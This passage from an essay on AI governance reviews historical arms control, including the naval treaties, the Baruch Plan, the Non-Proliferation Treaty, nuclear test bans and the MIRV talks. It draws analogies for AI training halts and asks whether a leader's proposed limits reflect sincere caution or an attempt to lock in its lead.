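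The London Naval Treaty of 1930 finally set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan's overall ratio in these ships rose to about 69%, close to its old demand, but its ratio for heavy cruisers was only 60%. According to a newspaper report in *The Ambassador in Japan (Castle) to the Acting Secretary of State*, Kato Kanji, by then chief of the naval staff, objected to this "inferior ratio" before the treaty was signed. The treaty also extended the halt on new capital ships to the end of 1936.

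### Japan leaves

On December 29, 1934, Japan announced that it would leave the Washington treaty. Members had to give two years' notice, so the text of Japan's notice, in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), set December 31, 1936, as the treaty's last day. Ambassador Hirosi Saito wrote in an accompanying note, *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*, that Japan wanted "the discontinuance of the ratio system". That autumn, Japan had asked for the same upper limit as Britain and the United States. Flat ceilings on AI training are closer to this request than to the ratios in the 1922 treaty.

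Changes in Japan's domestic politics, as well as the ratio, help explain why it left. Oh reports that in September 1928, a Japanese navy committee found that most of the service thought the Washington system had benefited Japan. In 1930, cheering crowds met the negotiators who returned from London. Then the Great Depression discredited the politicians who had defended naval limits. In May 1932, young officers murdered Prime Minister Inukai Tsuyoshi, and over the next two years the navy minister forced out many moderate senior officers.

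Even so, the treaty had helped create its own opponents. Asada notes that the Naval Academy's entering class of 1922 was less than a fifth the size of the previous one, and that three of the young officers involved in Inukai's murder came from the classes most affected by these cuts. Kato Tomosaburo, the treaty's most powerful defender in Japan, died in August 1923, while Kato Kanji built a following among officers who resented the ratio. The Depression gave these opponents their chance, but they had been denouncing the treaty for a decade.

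### Almost 15 years

The freeze stopped the race in capital ships from 1922 to the end of 1936. During that time Britain completed the two battleships the treaty allowed it, and the United States and Japan started no new ones. Japan abandoned 14 incomplete or planned capital ships, according to Osprey Publishing's *The Reconstruction of the Battle Fleet of the Imperial Japanese Navy*. By 1930, partly because of the treaty, arms spending had fallen from 47.8% of Japan's government budget to 28.4%.

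The leaders kept their rank in battleships throughout the period, but Japan gained on them in other ships. Goldstein and Maurer argue that the arms control system was one reason Britain and the United States rearmed too slowly in the 1930s. If so, the freeze eventually did the leaders some harm. In November 1937, less than a year after the limits expired, Japan began building the Yamato, a battleship nearly twice the size the treaty had allowed.

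## The Baruch Plan and the Non-Proliferation Treaty

Japan had battleships to bargain with in 1921, but no other country had nuclear weapons when the United States proposed international control of them in 1946. The Soviet Union saw the offer as a way to keep it behind, and refused. By 1968 it was a leader itself, and it joined the United States in proposing the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Most countries accepted the treaty, which let five countries keep nuclear weapons and forbade them to everyone else.

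### Baruch's offer

In January 1946 the United Nations set up a 12-member Atomic Energy Commission. American consultants, including the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon drafted a plan for it called the Acheson-Lilienthal report, after the two officials in charge. President Truman then chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier whom Congress trusted, as the American delegate. Baruch altered the plan and presented it on June 14.

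Baruch's speech, *The Baruch Plan* (1946), proposed an international authority that would own or manage every nuclear activity dangerous to world security. Only the authority could do research on atomic explosives, and it would license and inspect all other nuclear activities. The consultants had decided that inspection alone would fail, because most of the steps in producing nuclear power are also steps toward a bomb. If no government could run a dangerous plant, inspectors wouldn't have to work out what a plant was for, because any such plant outside the authority's control would be "an unambiguous danger signal".

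Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations, which he wanted to be "immediate, swift, and sure". He also wanted the permanent members of the Security Council to give up their veto in these cases. A government that seized one of the authority's plants might have a bomb within 12 months, he said, which left little time for debate. Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, side with critics of the time who thought the veto hardly mattered, because if a great power broke the treaty, the others could go to war whatever the Council decided.

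Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, answered five days later with a plan that reversed the order of events.

| | Baruch | Gromyko |
|---|---|---|
| First step | A survey of uranium and thorium, including Soviet deposits | A ban on making or using atomic weapons |
| When American bombs go | Once controls work, with no date | Within three months |
| Who runs dangerous plants | An international authority | National governments |
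| Inspection | By the authority, with free access | A committee would propose rules |
| Punishment | International, with no veto | National laws, and a Security Council that keeps its veto |

### Who would go first

If the Baruch Plan had collapsed after the survey, the United States would have learned where Soviet uranium was and kept all its bombs. Zaidi and Dafoe call this a "hidden U.S. veto", because Washington could abandon the process partway and lose little. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, made the same criticism in 1946. He said the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium supplies, and the Americans wanted to see both before deciding whether to continue. *Pravda* asked why the United States could go on making bombs through most of the transition. In October, Soviet foreign minister Vyacheslav Molotov told the General Assembly that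 the plan was a device for preserving the American monopoly.

American records support part of this charge. *The Baruch Plan* (Wu, 1972), a study for Congress, describes how the stages got into the Acheson-Lilienthal report. The consultants had not wanted to discuss them in detail, because doing so implied distrust and gave the plan a "made-in-America stamp", but Acheson's committee insisted. General Leslie Groves, who had run the bomb project, wanted explicit stages to show how Americans would fare if another country double-crossed them. The finished report said that all working plants would be in the United States during the transition, so the country would have the advantage if the system broke down. It also said that much of the American lead came from experience in running those plants, which the Americans would have kept even after their last bomb was gone.

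But the United States also had a reason to give up its bombs last. It had sent most of its soldiers home, while the Soviet Union kept large armies. Vannevar Bush, who had led American wartime science, warned that giving up the bomb in one step would leave the Soviets with the stronger military. Truman wrote to Baruch that the country should not "throw away our gun" until it was sure nobody else could arm.

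Gromyko's proposed sequence had the opposite flaw, so each government wanted the other to give up its main advantage first. The United States would have destroyed its bombs within three months, while inspection would have been left to a second agreement. Wu notes that the Soviets themselves recognized that nobody could guarantee this second agreement.

The Soviet Union also resisted inspection for its own reasons. That summer, Gromyko said the Americans greatly exaggerated the importance of inspection, according to the N.Z. Press Association's newspaper report *Atomic Energy Control*. In November Molotov cabled Stalin that the Americans were attacking the Soviet proposals for omitting international control, and Stalin let him add inspection to them. Their cables are in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, by the historian David Holloway. In later talks the Soviets accepted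 periodic inspections of declared plants, but not international ownership or permanent inspectors.

At the end of December, ten members of the commission voted for a report based on Baruch's proposals, and the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The Soviet veto in the Security Council still blocked the plan. Talks continued until November 1949, and by then the Soviet Union had tested its own bomb.

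### Whether Washington meant it

Historians judge some of the Americans involved as more sincere than others. According to Zaidi and Dafoe's review of the historical research, the drafters of the Acheson-Lilienthal report seem to have sincerely believed that the plan could work, but Baruch was weakly committed at best. He and his advisers thought they were offering as much as the United States safely could, and they preferred no deal to a more generous one because they expected the United States to dominate atomic weapons for decades. Some historians suspect that Baruch designed the plan as propaganda. Truman was interested early in 1946 but soon concluded that concessions would not restrain Soviet foreign policy. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that his administration was negotiating only for propaganda by the middle of the year.

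Officials' views depended partly on how long they expected the American lead to last. In September 1944 Bush and the chemist James Conant advised the government that other countries could catch up within four years, and they recommended sharing scientific information under international inspection. Groves usually said the Soviets would need 20 years. He told Congress that without an enforceable ban, the United States must have "the best, the biggest and the most" atomic weapons. As in the index example, those who expected the lead to shrink had more reason to want a limit. Bush and Conant were also right about the timing, since the first Soviet test came in August 1949, four years after the first American one.

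Better American terms would probably not have won Soviet agreement. Stalin had launched a crash program to build the bomb in August 1945, and forty years later Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) cites a study by Boudreaux and colleagues, which concludes that Moscow rejected the plan because it looked like an attempt to cement American dominance. That is at most part of the explanation. The Soviet complaint about the plan's stages was largely correct, but it also suited a government that had no intention of ending its bomb program.

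Zaidi and Dafoe think that only very different circumstances could have saved the Baruch Plan, such as equal military power or a Soviet Union willing to accept junior status. A rival that is behind in AI could likewise have a sound objection to a proposal and still be unwilling to accept a better one. Its counterproposal can help show what it would accept. Gromyko's counterproposal was so one-sided that historians believe Moscow never expected Washington to accept it.

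### The line of January 1, 1967

By the mid-1960s Britain, France and China had also tested nuclear weapons. President Kennedy had said in 1963 that he feared 15 to 25 countries might have them during the 1970s. The United States and the Soviet Union now shared an interest in preventing that, and they led the drafting of the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which opened for signature on July 1, 1968.

The Non-Proliferation Treaty defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that made and exploded a nuclear device before January 1, 1967. That date covered all five countries that had tested, including China, whose first test was in October 1964. The date had already passed when Washington and Moscow presented their joint draft in August 1967, so no country could rush to test a bomb and qualify. An AI treaty that exempted every model finished before some future date would encourage developers to rush to finish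 models before then.

The *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office, gives the two groups different duties. The five nuclear-weapon states may not hand over nuclear weapons or help others make them. All other members must forgo nuclear weapons and let the International Atomic Energy Agency inspect all their peaceful nuclear work, which the treaty does not require of the five. Changing the cut-off date that separates the groups would take an amendment approved by a majority of all members, including every nuclear-weapon state in the treaty, so any one of the five could block it.

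Countries that gave up the bomb got several things in return:

| Article | What it offers | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| IV | A right to civil nuclear energy, and "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment and knowledge | How much the suppliers must share |
| VI | Talks "in good faith" on ending the arms race and on disarmament | Any date or number of weapons |
| VIII | A conference after five years to review the treaty, and later ones if a majority asks | Any penalty for lack of progress |
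| X | A right to leave on three months' notice if "extraordinary events" threaten a country's supreme interests | What counts as extraordinary, since the departing country decides for itself |

The Non-Proliferation Treaty required its members to meet after 25 years and decide by majority whether to extend it. It is much easier to leave than MIRI's draft AI treaty, under which a departing country would have to give a year's notice and lose its large chip clusters.

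The Non-Proliferation Treaty offered countries without nuclear weapons less than the Baruch Plan had in one respect. Under Baruch's plan, the United States would eventually have given up its bombs, though nobody knew when. The treaty only requires the five recognized nuclear-weapon states to negotiate on disarmament.

### The critics outside the line

In June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions, according to *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1969), a reprint in a law journal. India, Brazil, Argentina and France abstained and South Africa voted in favor, according to the list of votes published by the IAEA, the agency that would carry out the inspections. South Africa later built six nuclear bombs in secret.

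West Germany had promised in 1954 not to make nuclear weapons, so it was giving up less under the treaty than it seemed. Many of its objections concerned industry. German companies hoped to sell reactors abroad, and they feared that foreign inspectors would learn their designs while American competitors faced no inspections. Konrad Adenauer, the former chancellor, compared the treaty to the Morgenthau Plan, an American wartime proposal to strip Germany of heavy industry.

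President Johnson answered in December 1967 by offering to open American civil nuclear plants to the same inspectors. The offer gave up no military advantage, but it addressed the complaint about unfair competition. West Germany signed the treaty in 1969 and ratified it in 1975. Weeks later it agreed to sell Brazil up to eight reactors and the technology for making nuclear fuel, so the treaty had not shut German companies out of the market. An AI leader could make a similar offer by accepting the audits it asks of others.

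India's complaint was harder to answer. It had wanted the nuclear powers to accept limits at the same time as everyone else. It had also lost a border war to China in 1962, two years before China's first nuclear test, and the treaty would have barred India from building nuclear weapons while letting China keep its own. In 1974 India exploded a nuclear device that it called peaceful. It objected to the 1996 test ban on grounds similar to its objection to the treaty, and openly tested weapons in 1998. That year Jaswant Singh, an adviser to the prime minister, published an essay titled "Against Nuclear Apartheid", and the phrase became the best-known name for the complaint.

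China denounced the treaty too, calling it a plot by the two superpowers to preserve their monopoly. But the cut-off date made China one of the five recognized nuclear powers, and it joined on those terms in March 1992. France followed that August. The rules were still as unequal as in 1968, but China had come to see the benefits of keeping its neighbors from getting the bomb. It probably also wanted to repair its standing abroad after the Tiananmen killings of 1989. If this is a guide, Beijing would object much less to an AI trigger that recognized China as one of the leaders.

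### How far the ladder charge holds

Since 1968 India, Pakistan and North Korea have tested nuclear weapons. Israel has never admitted having any, but it probably built its first around the cut-off date. South Africa dismantled its bombs and joined the treaty in 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory and joined as non-nuclear states. The number of countries with the bomb has therefore grown by about four, far fewer than Kennedy feared.

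The treaty is only part of the reason more countries did not build nuclear weapons. Some countries relied on American protection, and Washington pressed South Korea and Taiwan to abandon their programs. Others found the bomb too expensive or saw little use for it. Inspections failed in some cases. Iraq ran a large secret program while a member of the treaty, and inspectors learned its full extent only after the 1991 Gulf War. North Korea joined in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

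The five have disarmed much less than non-nuclear members hoped. The world had nearly 40,000 nuclear warheads in 1968 and about 70,000 in 1986. By 2025 it had roughly 12,000, a cut of more than 80% from the peak. The largest reductions followed the end of the Cold War, which probably did more than Article VI to cause them. None of the five has disarmed completely, and China's arsenal has been growing.

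In 1995, the non-nuclear members also gave up their best means of pressure by agreeing to extend the treaty indefinitely. They could have extended it for a fixed period and demanded more disarmament before renewing it. In 2017, 122 countries voted for a separate treaty banning nuclear weapons, but no nuclear-armed state has joined it.

The promise to share civil technology was kept better, with some exceptions. After India's 1974 explosion, which used plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes, exporting countries formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group and restricted sales of the most sensitive equipment. Developing countries complained that these restrictions took back part of what Article IV had offered. In 2008 the same group let India buy civil nuclear technology, one of the treaty's main benefits, although India had never signed the treaty and kept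 its nuclear weapons.

The ladder charge is therefore right about military rank, because the five used nuclear weapons to become or remain great powers and then closed that route to others. It is weaker on economic development, because a country doesn't need bombs to generate electricity or grow rich. West Germany and Japan prospered without them. Followers in AI would find a halt harder to accept, since the most capable models are useful for both military and civil work.

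### Why countries accepted an unequal rule

About 190 countries have joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Nearly all of them agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons, even though the treaty let five countries keep theirs, partly because it also restrained their neighbors.

Suppose two rival neighbors have no nuclear weapons. Each values being the only one with the bomb at 3, neither having it at 2, both having it at 1, and being the only one without it at 0. With no treaty, each does better by building the bomb, getting 3 instead of 2 if the other doesn't build and 1 instead of 0 if it does, so both build it and get 1. If a treaty with effective inspections stops both, each gets 2. The five nuclear states recognized by the treaty keep their bombs in either case. Even if the neighbors resent that inequality enough to take half a point off, each gets 1.5 instead of 1.

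The result depends on whether the treaty restrains the rival a country fears most:

| Main rival | Country's value with no treaty | Country's value if it joins |
|---|---|---|
| Has no bomb and also joins | 1 | 2 |
| Has no bomb yet but stays out and builds one | 1 | 0 |
| Is one of the five | 1 | 0 |

Argentina and Brazil fit the first case. Both refused to join the treaty for decades, but in 1991 they agreed to inspect each other's nuclear plants, and Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. Pakistan fits the second case, since it long said it would sign if India did. India fits the third because of China. West Germany and Japan also faced rivals among the five, but the American promise to defend them made it much less dangerous to go without a bomb. The values are invented and leave out cost and prestige, but they roughly predict who refused.

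A rule can therefore be unfair and still leave most followers better off than no rule would. Critics can point to the treaty's cut-off date to show that it is unfair, but to show that it is useless to followers, they would have to argue that those countries would be safer if their neighbors were also free to build the bomb. India could make that argument for itself, but it is implausible for most members. Unfairness still matters, because members who feel cheated have less reason to help enforce the treaty against others.

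An AI halt would divide countries in a similar way. A country without a frontier developer could gain if the halt kept its neighbors from building dangerous models, even if American companies kept what they had. China's position is closer to India's in 1968, since the rival it fears most would be in the privileged group. But in one respect a common halt would offer China more than the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered India, because it would stop the leader from building stronger models, while the treaty let the five recognized nuclear states go on improving their weapons.

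## Nuclear test bans and the talks on multiple warheads

A test ban was the obvious way to stop the five recognized nuclear powers from improving their weapons, and it is the closest match in arms control to a capability trigger. Exploding a bomb shows what a country can build, and the measurements help its scientists build a better one. A ban therefore keeps each country at roughly its current level, and a country that has just finished a round of tests gives up the least.

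### The hydrogen bomb test of 1952

In October 1949, weeks after President Truman announced the first Soviet atomic explosion, American scientists debated whether to develop the hydrogen bomb, which has no natural limit on its power. Two government advisers, the physicists Enrico Fermi and I.I. Rabi, suggested inviting other countries to join a pledge not to build it. They thought the pledge could work without inspectors because instruments outside a country would probably detect a test. According to a 1982 essay by McGeorge Bundy in The New York Review of Books, nobody presented this option to Truman. He asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, heard that they could, and in January 1950 told his officials to go ahead with it.

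The idea came up again in 1952, when the Americans had a workable design and planned to test it that autumn. Dean Acheson, the secretary of state, had gathered a panel on disarmament that included J. Robert Oppenheimer and Vannevar Bush, with Bundy as its secretary. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of Meeting With the Panel of Consultants on Disarmament* (1952) record that on May 6 Bush suggested promising not to test a hydrogen bomb if the Soviet Union promised the same. Washington would then learn whether Moscow kept its word without inspecting Soviet territory. Bush offered this only as an illustration, but Galison and Bernstein, in a 1989 history of the dispute, report that the panel later sought to postpone the autumn test and ban all thermonuclear tests.

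The proposed limit was just above what the United States, the leader, had already done. If the United States had cared only about staying ahead, the limit would have suited it, because it had far more ordinary atomic bombs than the Soviet Union and could still improve them. Two weeks after the first hydrogen explosion, the Americans tested an atomic bomb about 40 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima.

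The United States refused anyway. Acheson and the military leaders wanted the new weapon and the political power they expected from it. Edward Teller, the weapon's chief scientific advocate, wrote in August that the Russians might have got much further than the Americans. At the May meeting John Ferguson, a State Department planner, had raised the problem that a ban without inspectors would undercut the American position, held since the Baruch Plan, that inspection must come first.

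Personal distrust also hurt the proposal. Supporters of the hydrogen bomb were already accusing Oppenheimer of obstructing it, and his support for a delay became one of the accusations at his 1954 security hearing, according to an article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2025). By autumn, preparations were so far along that government advisers thought even a short postponement would be wasteful. Galison and Bernstein say that Truman tried to move the test past the presidential election, but Bundy says in his essay that Truman rejected that idea as letting politics interfere with national security. The test took place on November 1, three days before the vote.

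The physicist Herbert York later argued that the United States could safely have waited to develop the hydrogen bomb. The Americans took 33 months from Truman's order to their first hydrogen explosion. If they had started only after the Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear bomb in August 1953, the same schedule would have led to a test in the spring of 1956, about half a year after the first true Soviet hydrogen bomb exploded in November 1955. They would have had their large atomic stockpile in the meantime. Bundy found York's case persuasive technically but not politically, because any president who had held back alone would have suffered badly when the Soviet test came.

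Testing may also have helped the Soviet Union. The Bulletin article argues that fallout from the American explosion could have revealed the key to the design, which was to compress the fuel strongly. Others doubt that Soviet scientists learned it this way, but the article reports that British scientists did learn it from the debris of the 1955 Soviet test.

Nobody knows whether Stalin would have accepted a ban, because nobody proposed one to him. Andrei Sakharov, who helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb, wrote in his memoirs that Stalin's government would have seen American restraint as a trick or as stupidity, and would have continued its own work either way. If Sakharov was right, the offer would have failed even though the panel was sincere.

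### Stopping after one's own tests

In March 1954 an American nuclear test in the Pacific was nearly twice as powerful as expected, and its fallout sickened the crew of a Japanese fishing boat. India's prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, called for a "standstill agreement" on testing. President Eisenhower also considered a moratorium, largely for the sake of America's image. Without one, he told his National Security Council, people might go on thinking "we're skunks, saber-rattlers and warmongers". The Joint Chiefs of Staff, the secretary of defense and the head of the Atomic Energy Commission all opposed the idea, and Eisenhower gave it up in June.

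Later that year the State Department considered a suggestion that the West offer Moscow a moratorium for the propaganda advantage, on the assumption that Moscow was certain to refuse. Gerard Smith, an adviser to Secretary of State John Foster Dulles, recommended against it, and Dulles approved his recommendation. Smith was the chief American negotiator in the 1970 talks discussed below.

On March 31, 1958, the Soviet Union announced that it would stop testing and invited others to do the same. It had just finished a long series of tests, and the United States was about to begin one. The United States went ahead, and the Soviet Union resumed testing before all three nuclear powers stopped in early November. The pause was supposed to last a year while they negotiated a treaty in Geneva, but the talks went slowly, and Time reported that the United States and Britain had extended it to the end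 of 1959.

American officials were divided over whether a test ban would preserve their lead over the Soviet Union. Eisenhower's science advisers concluded in the spring of 1958 that it would, but the Pentagon disagreed. The U.S. Department of Defense's *The Effects of a Total Suspension or Cessation of Nuclear Testing* (1958) went to a government panel comparing where the two countries would stand if all tests ended that September. In it, the department called it untenable to assume that further tests mattered more to the Soviets than to the United States.

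According to one technical assessment published by the U.S. State Department, if testing were suspended, the United States would be close to the limit of what was possible in heavy warheads and reasonably well advanced in medium ones. But the light warheads the country wanted for submarine missiles and missile defense might need many more tests, as might cheap battlefield weapons and "clean" bombs with little fallout. A ban would have protected the American lead in heavy warheads but stopped progress on light ones. Both camps could therefore be partly right, since whether a ban seemed to help the United States depended on which weapons an official thought would matter.

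The same assessment warned that the weapons laboratories would decline during a suspension, and faster if their staff believed it was permanent. A halt could therefore leave a leader's visible advantage unchanged while weakening its ability to restart.

By the summer of 1961 the military wanted to resume testing. The U.S. State Department's *Report of the Ad Hoc Panel on Nuclear Testing* had reviewed both countries' warheads and the American ability to detect Soviet tests. Bundy, by then Kennedy's national security adviser, noted on August 8 in *Memorandum from Bundy to President Kennedy* that the panel's argument implied a temporary delay would do no critical harm. He also criticized a military paper for arguing that American strategy made better weapons especially valuable to the United States and implying that the Soviets had no such need. He wrote that soldiers tend to dwell on what new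 weapons would do for their own side and play down what the enemy could gain from the same opportunity. That bias leads officials to reject a halt that might serve them, because they count only the tests their own side would lose.

Three weeks later the Soviet Union announced that it was resuming tests. It carried out more than 50 by early November, including the largest nuclear explosion in history. The United States tested underground within two weeks but needed nearly eight months to resume tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet Union had evidently prepared during the moratorium, and no system was in place to monitor such preparations.

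The partial test ban of August 1963 prohibited tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water. It allowed underground tests because the two sides couldn't agree on how many inspections they would need to tell small explosions from earthquakes. Robert McNamara, the American defense secretary, told senators that the United States had more experience with underground testing, so the treaty would slow Soviet progress and "prolong the duration of our technological superiority". Teller testified against it, partly because he thought missile defense needed atmospheric tests. The Senate approved the treaty by 80 votes to 19.

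Officials rarely describe lock-in in public as plainly as McNamara did in that sentence. But fallout was a real danger, and the treaty largely ended it. The treaty did much less to slow the arms race, since the United States carried out roughly 700 more tests underground.

### China calls the partial ban a fraud

China had no bomb in 1963 but was close to one. The Soviet Union had promised to help it build one and then, by China's account, broken the agreement in June 1959. When the Soviet Union negotiated a test ban with the United States and Britain, Chinese leaders suspected that all three meant to keep China from getting the bomb. On July 29 a Chinese broadcast charged that the United States wanted the treaty only to continue "nuclear blackmail", according to the New Zealand Press Association's *Nuclear Blackmail*. Two days later the Chinese government issued a formal statement calling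 the treaty "a big fraud to fool the people of the world".

China also made a counterproposal, printed in Peking Review (1963). Every country would promise to prohibit and destroy nuclear weapons completely, and would not use, manufacture, test, import or export them. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Chinese Government Statement on the Complete Prohibition and Total Destruction* says China wanted the world's heads of government to meet and discuss the proposal.

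China's proposal served its own interests as much as the partial ban served those of the three powers. They would have had to give up their arsenals, while China had no nuclear weapons yet. China also risked nothing by proposing it, because none of the three was going to agree.

The Soviet reply did little to calm Chinese suspicions. NZPA-Reuter's *China's Economy Not Ready For Atom Bombs* quotes a statement from Moscow that China was not yet "ready to produce nuclear arms in any quantity", and that making two or three bombs would exhaust its economy. The Soviet Union was telling China, which was behind it in nuclear arms, that catching up would be harmful, much as free traders had once told poorer countries that tariffs would harm them.

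China tested its first bomb on October 16, 1964. In a statement that day, *The Atomic Bomb* (1964), the Chinese government said it was developing nuclear weapons "under compulsion" because of American threats. It repeated that the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union had meant the 1963 treaty to protect their "nuclear monopoly" and tie other countries' hands.

The evidence partly supports China's charge. The treaty banned tests above ground, which are the easiest first tests for a newcomer, while established powers could afford to test underground. McNamara did want to prolong a lead, though over the Soviet Union. Kennedy also wanted to stop China. During the Moscow talks he told his negotiator, Averell Harriman, to find out whether Khrushchev would help prevent a Chinese bomb or accept American action against it, but Khrushchev wasn't interested.

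The treaty, however, did nothing to hold China back, because it bound only the countries that joined and China didn't. China tested a hydrogen bomb in June 1967, less than three years after its first atomic one, and went on testing in the atmosphere until 1980. More than 100 other countries did sign, including India, so evidently many governments without nuclear weapons thought the treaty was worth having. The current Chinese charge that American AI leaders want to turn their lead into rules is close to the one from 1963, and China could again refuse to join if a rule binds only those who accept it.

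### Missiles with several warheads

By 1970 the United States was ahead in developing multiple independently targetable reentry vehicles (MIRVs), which let one missile carry several warheads and send each to a different target. It had first tested MIRVs in August 1968 and was about to install them on its missiles. The Soviet Union had tested a missile that scattered three warheads around one target, but had not tested a true MIRV.

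The United States and the Soviet Union were then holding their first talks on limiting strategic weapons. On April 9, 1970, the US Senate voted 72 to 6 to urge a mutual suspension of tests and deployment. In Vienna that month, the American delegation under Gerard Smith proposed a ban, and the Soviet delegation responded by proposing a different one.

| | American offer | Soviet offer |
|---|---|---|
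| Flight tests | Banned | Allowed |
| Production | Allowed | Banned |
| Deployment on missiles | Banned | Banned |
| Inspectors at missile sites | Required | None |

Under the American terms, the Soviet Union could never have developed MIRVs it trusted, because it hadn't tested any. The United States had done most of its testing and could have built and stored them. If the agreement had collapsed, the United States could have installed its MIRVs while Soviet engineers were still in the early stages of development.

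The Soviet terms would have let those engineers finish their work, but they would have halted American production and canceled the deployment planned for that June. Once Soviet tests succeeded, both countries would have had a proven design but no weapon in service. The Americans also had no way to check Soviet factories from outside, so a country that cheated could have gone straight from testing to a secret stockpile.

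There were respectable reasons for the American position. Radar and other instruments could follow a missile test from outside Soviet territory, but a satellite photograph of a silo couldn't show how many warheads its missile carried. A ban on flight tests was therefore the natural choice for anyone who wanted limits that both sides could check, as a test ban had been for Fermi and Rabi. The demand for inspectors is harder to defend. The Soviet Union had refused such inspections for more than 20 years, and a test ban could have achieved much of the same result without them. Many critics concluded that the White House had added the demand so that Moscow would reject the proposal.

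The Soviets rejected the American proposal, and the Americans rejected the Soviet one. Neither side tried very hard to find a compromise. One possible compromise was a ban on both testing and deployment, with no on-site inspections. The Americans would still have known more than the Soviets, but they would have had nothing deployed and could no longer have tested their design.

The United States deployed its first MIRVs in June 1970, with three warheads on each missile. The arms agreement of May 1972 limited the number of missile launchers but not MIRVs. The Soviet Union tested its own MIRVs in 1973 and soon began to deploy them. The American lead had lasted about five years. The technology then favored the Soviet Union, whose missiles were larger and could carry more warheads, up to ten on the biggest.

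MIRVs also made a first strike more tempting. Suppose an attacker needs two warheads to be confident of destroying one missile in its silo. To destroy 100 missiles, it must fire 200 missiles if each carries one warhead, but only 20 if each carries ten. American planners worried about this calculation for much of the following decade.

In December 1974 Henry Kissinger, who had been Nixon's national security adviser during the talks, told reporters he wished he had "thought through the implications of a MIRVed world" more carefully in 1969 and 1970. A leading country can misjudge its own interests, as the United States did when it protected a lead that turned out to be temporary and gave up a halt that would have kept both countries from ever having the weapon.

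### The comprehensive ban of 1996

In January 1994, negotiators in Geneva began work on a ban on all nuclear explosions. By then the United States, Russia and Britain had stopped testing, but France and China had not finished their tests.

| Country | Tests before the ban opened for signature | Most recent test at that point |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 1,030 | September 1992 |
| Soviet Union | 715 | October 1990 |
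| France | 210 | January 1996 |
| Britain | 45 | November 1991 |
| China | 45 | July 1996 |
| India | 1 | May 1974 |

China conducted six of its nuclear tests during the negotiations. Its government said during the talks that it wanted a "fair, reasonable and verifiable" treaty that year. China conducted its last test on July 29, 1996, and suspended testing the next day. Our China Story's *Chinese government suspended nuclear testing* summarizes the announcement, which said that more than 30 years of effort had given China a streamlined and effective nuclear force. On September 24, China became the second country to sign the treaty, after the United States, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs.

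The ministry adds that China restated its consistent position in favor of destroying all nuclear weapons. China's language had hardly changed since 1963, when it was a year away from its first test and called a partial test ban a fraud. But it signed a much stricter ban in 1996, having just completed a series of tests. France similarly carried out six final tests in the Pacific before it gave up testing.

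India had gone from supporting a test ban to opposing the treaty. Nehru had asked for a halt to testing in 1954, when India had no weapons program, and in 1993 India co-sponsored the UN resolution calling for a comprehensive ban. In 1996 it refused to sign. Its ambassador, Arundhati Ghose, objected that the treaty had no timetable for nuclear disarmament. The treaty also banned only explosions, so countries that had conducted hundreds of tests could keep improving their weapons with computer simulations and small experiments that stop short of a nuclear chain reaction, while India had data from only one explosion.

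India's third objection was that, for its own security, it didn't want to give up its nuclear options while China, which had nuclear weapons, and Pakistan, which was close to having them, kept theirs. It also resented a clause that prevented the treaty from taking effect until 44 named countries, including India, had ratified it, because it expected the others to press it to join. After India blocked the text in Geneva, the treaty's supporters took it to the UN General Assembly, which adopted it by 158 votes to 3.

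The complaint about data was sound, and it is the one that applies most directly to AI. A developer that had completed hundreds of large training runs before a halt would know far more than its followers about how to improve a model within the rules. But India's government also wanted to remain free to test. In December 1995 American satellites had spotted preparations for a test in the Rajasthan desert, and Washington had pressed India to call it off. India finally tested in May 1998, and Pakistan followed within weeks. India then announced its own moratorium, which suggests that in 1996 it had objected more to the timing of a halt than to the halt itself.

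The US Senate rejected the test ban treaty by 51 to 48 in October 1999, which is evidence against the charge that the ban mainly served to lock in the American lead. The United States had more test data than all other countries combined, yet a majority of its senators thought the ban would do the country more harm than good. Opponents doubted that monitors could catch small tests and that the arsenal would stay reliable without explosions. China never ratified the treaty either, and it has not taken effect.

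### Reading a position from a line

The limits each country proposed or accepted are fairly good evidence of where it stood. In 1958 the Soviet Union proposed a halt to testing after its own tests and before the next American ones. In the 1970 talks on multiple warheads (MIRVs), the United States and the Soviet Union each wanted to ban the stage at which the other would benefit more. China signed the test ban in 1996, when it could manage without further tests. Someone who knew only the texts and the dates could have made a decent guess at how far each government believed it had progressed. Governments misjudge their positions, though, as the Americans did with MIRVs.

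Where a line is drawn doesn't show why it was drawn there. Bush and Oppenheimer put theirs where it would have kept the United States ahead, yet hardly anyone suspects them of wanting to freeze the Soviet Union, and their colleagues suspected Oppenheimer of the opposite. A planner who cared only about staying ahead could have drawn the same line as one who feared the hydrogen bomb, because the leader is still ahead at the last moment before a dangerous test.

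Even an open statement of self-interest can be weak evidence of motive, because the speaker may be trying to win over skeptics. McNamara was addressing senators who feared that a treaty would help Moscow, and he needed two-thirds of the Senate's votes, so he had good reason to stress American superiority, whatever he and Kennedy thought about fallout or the spread of nuclear weapons. Amodei's prediction that his measures would widen America's lead is hard to interpret for the same reason, since he needs the support of officials in Washington who worry more about China than about AI.

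## Telling a lock-in from sincere caution

What a leader gives up is better evidence of its motives than where it draws the line, though it takes some care to read.

### How little the proposal itself shows

In the index example, a leader could propose that everyone stop at 110 because it fears a model at 120, or only because it fears losing its lead. It would probably give the same public reasons in either case.

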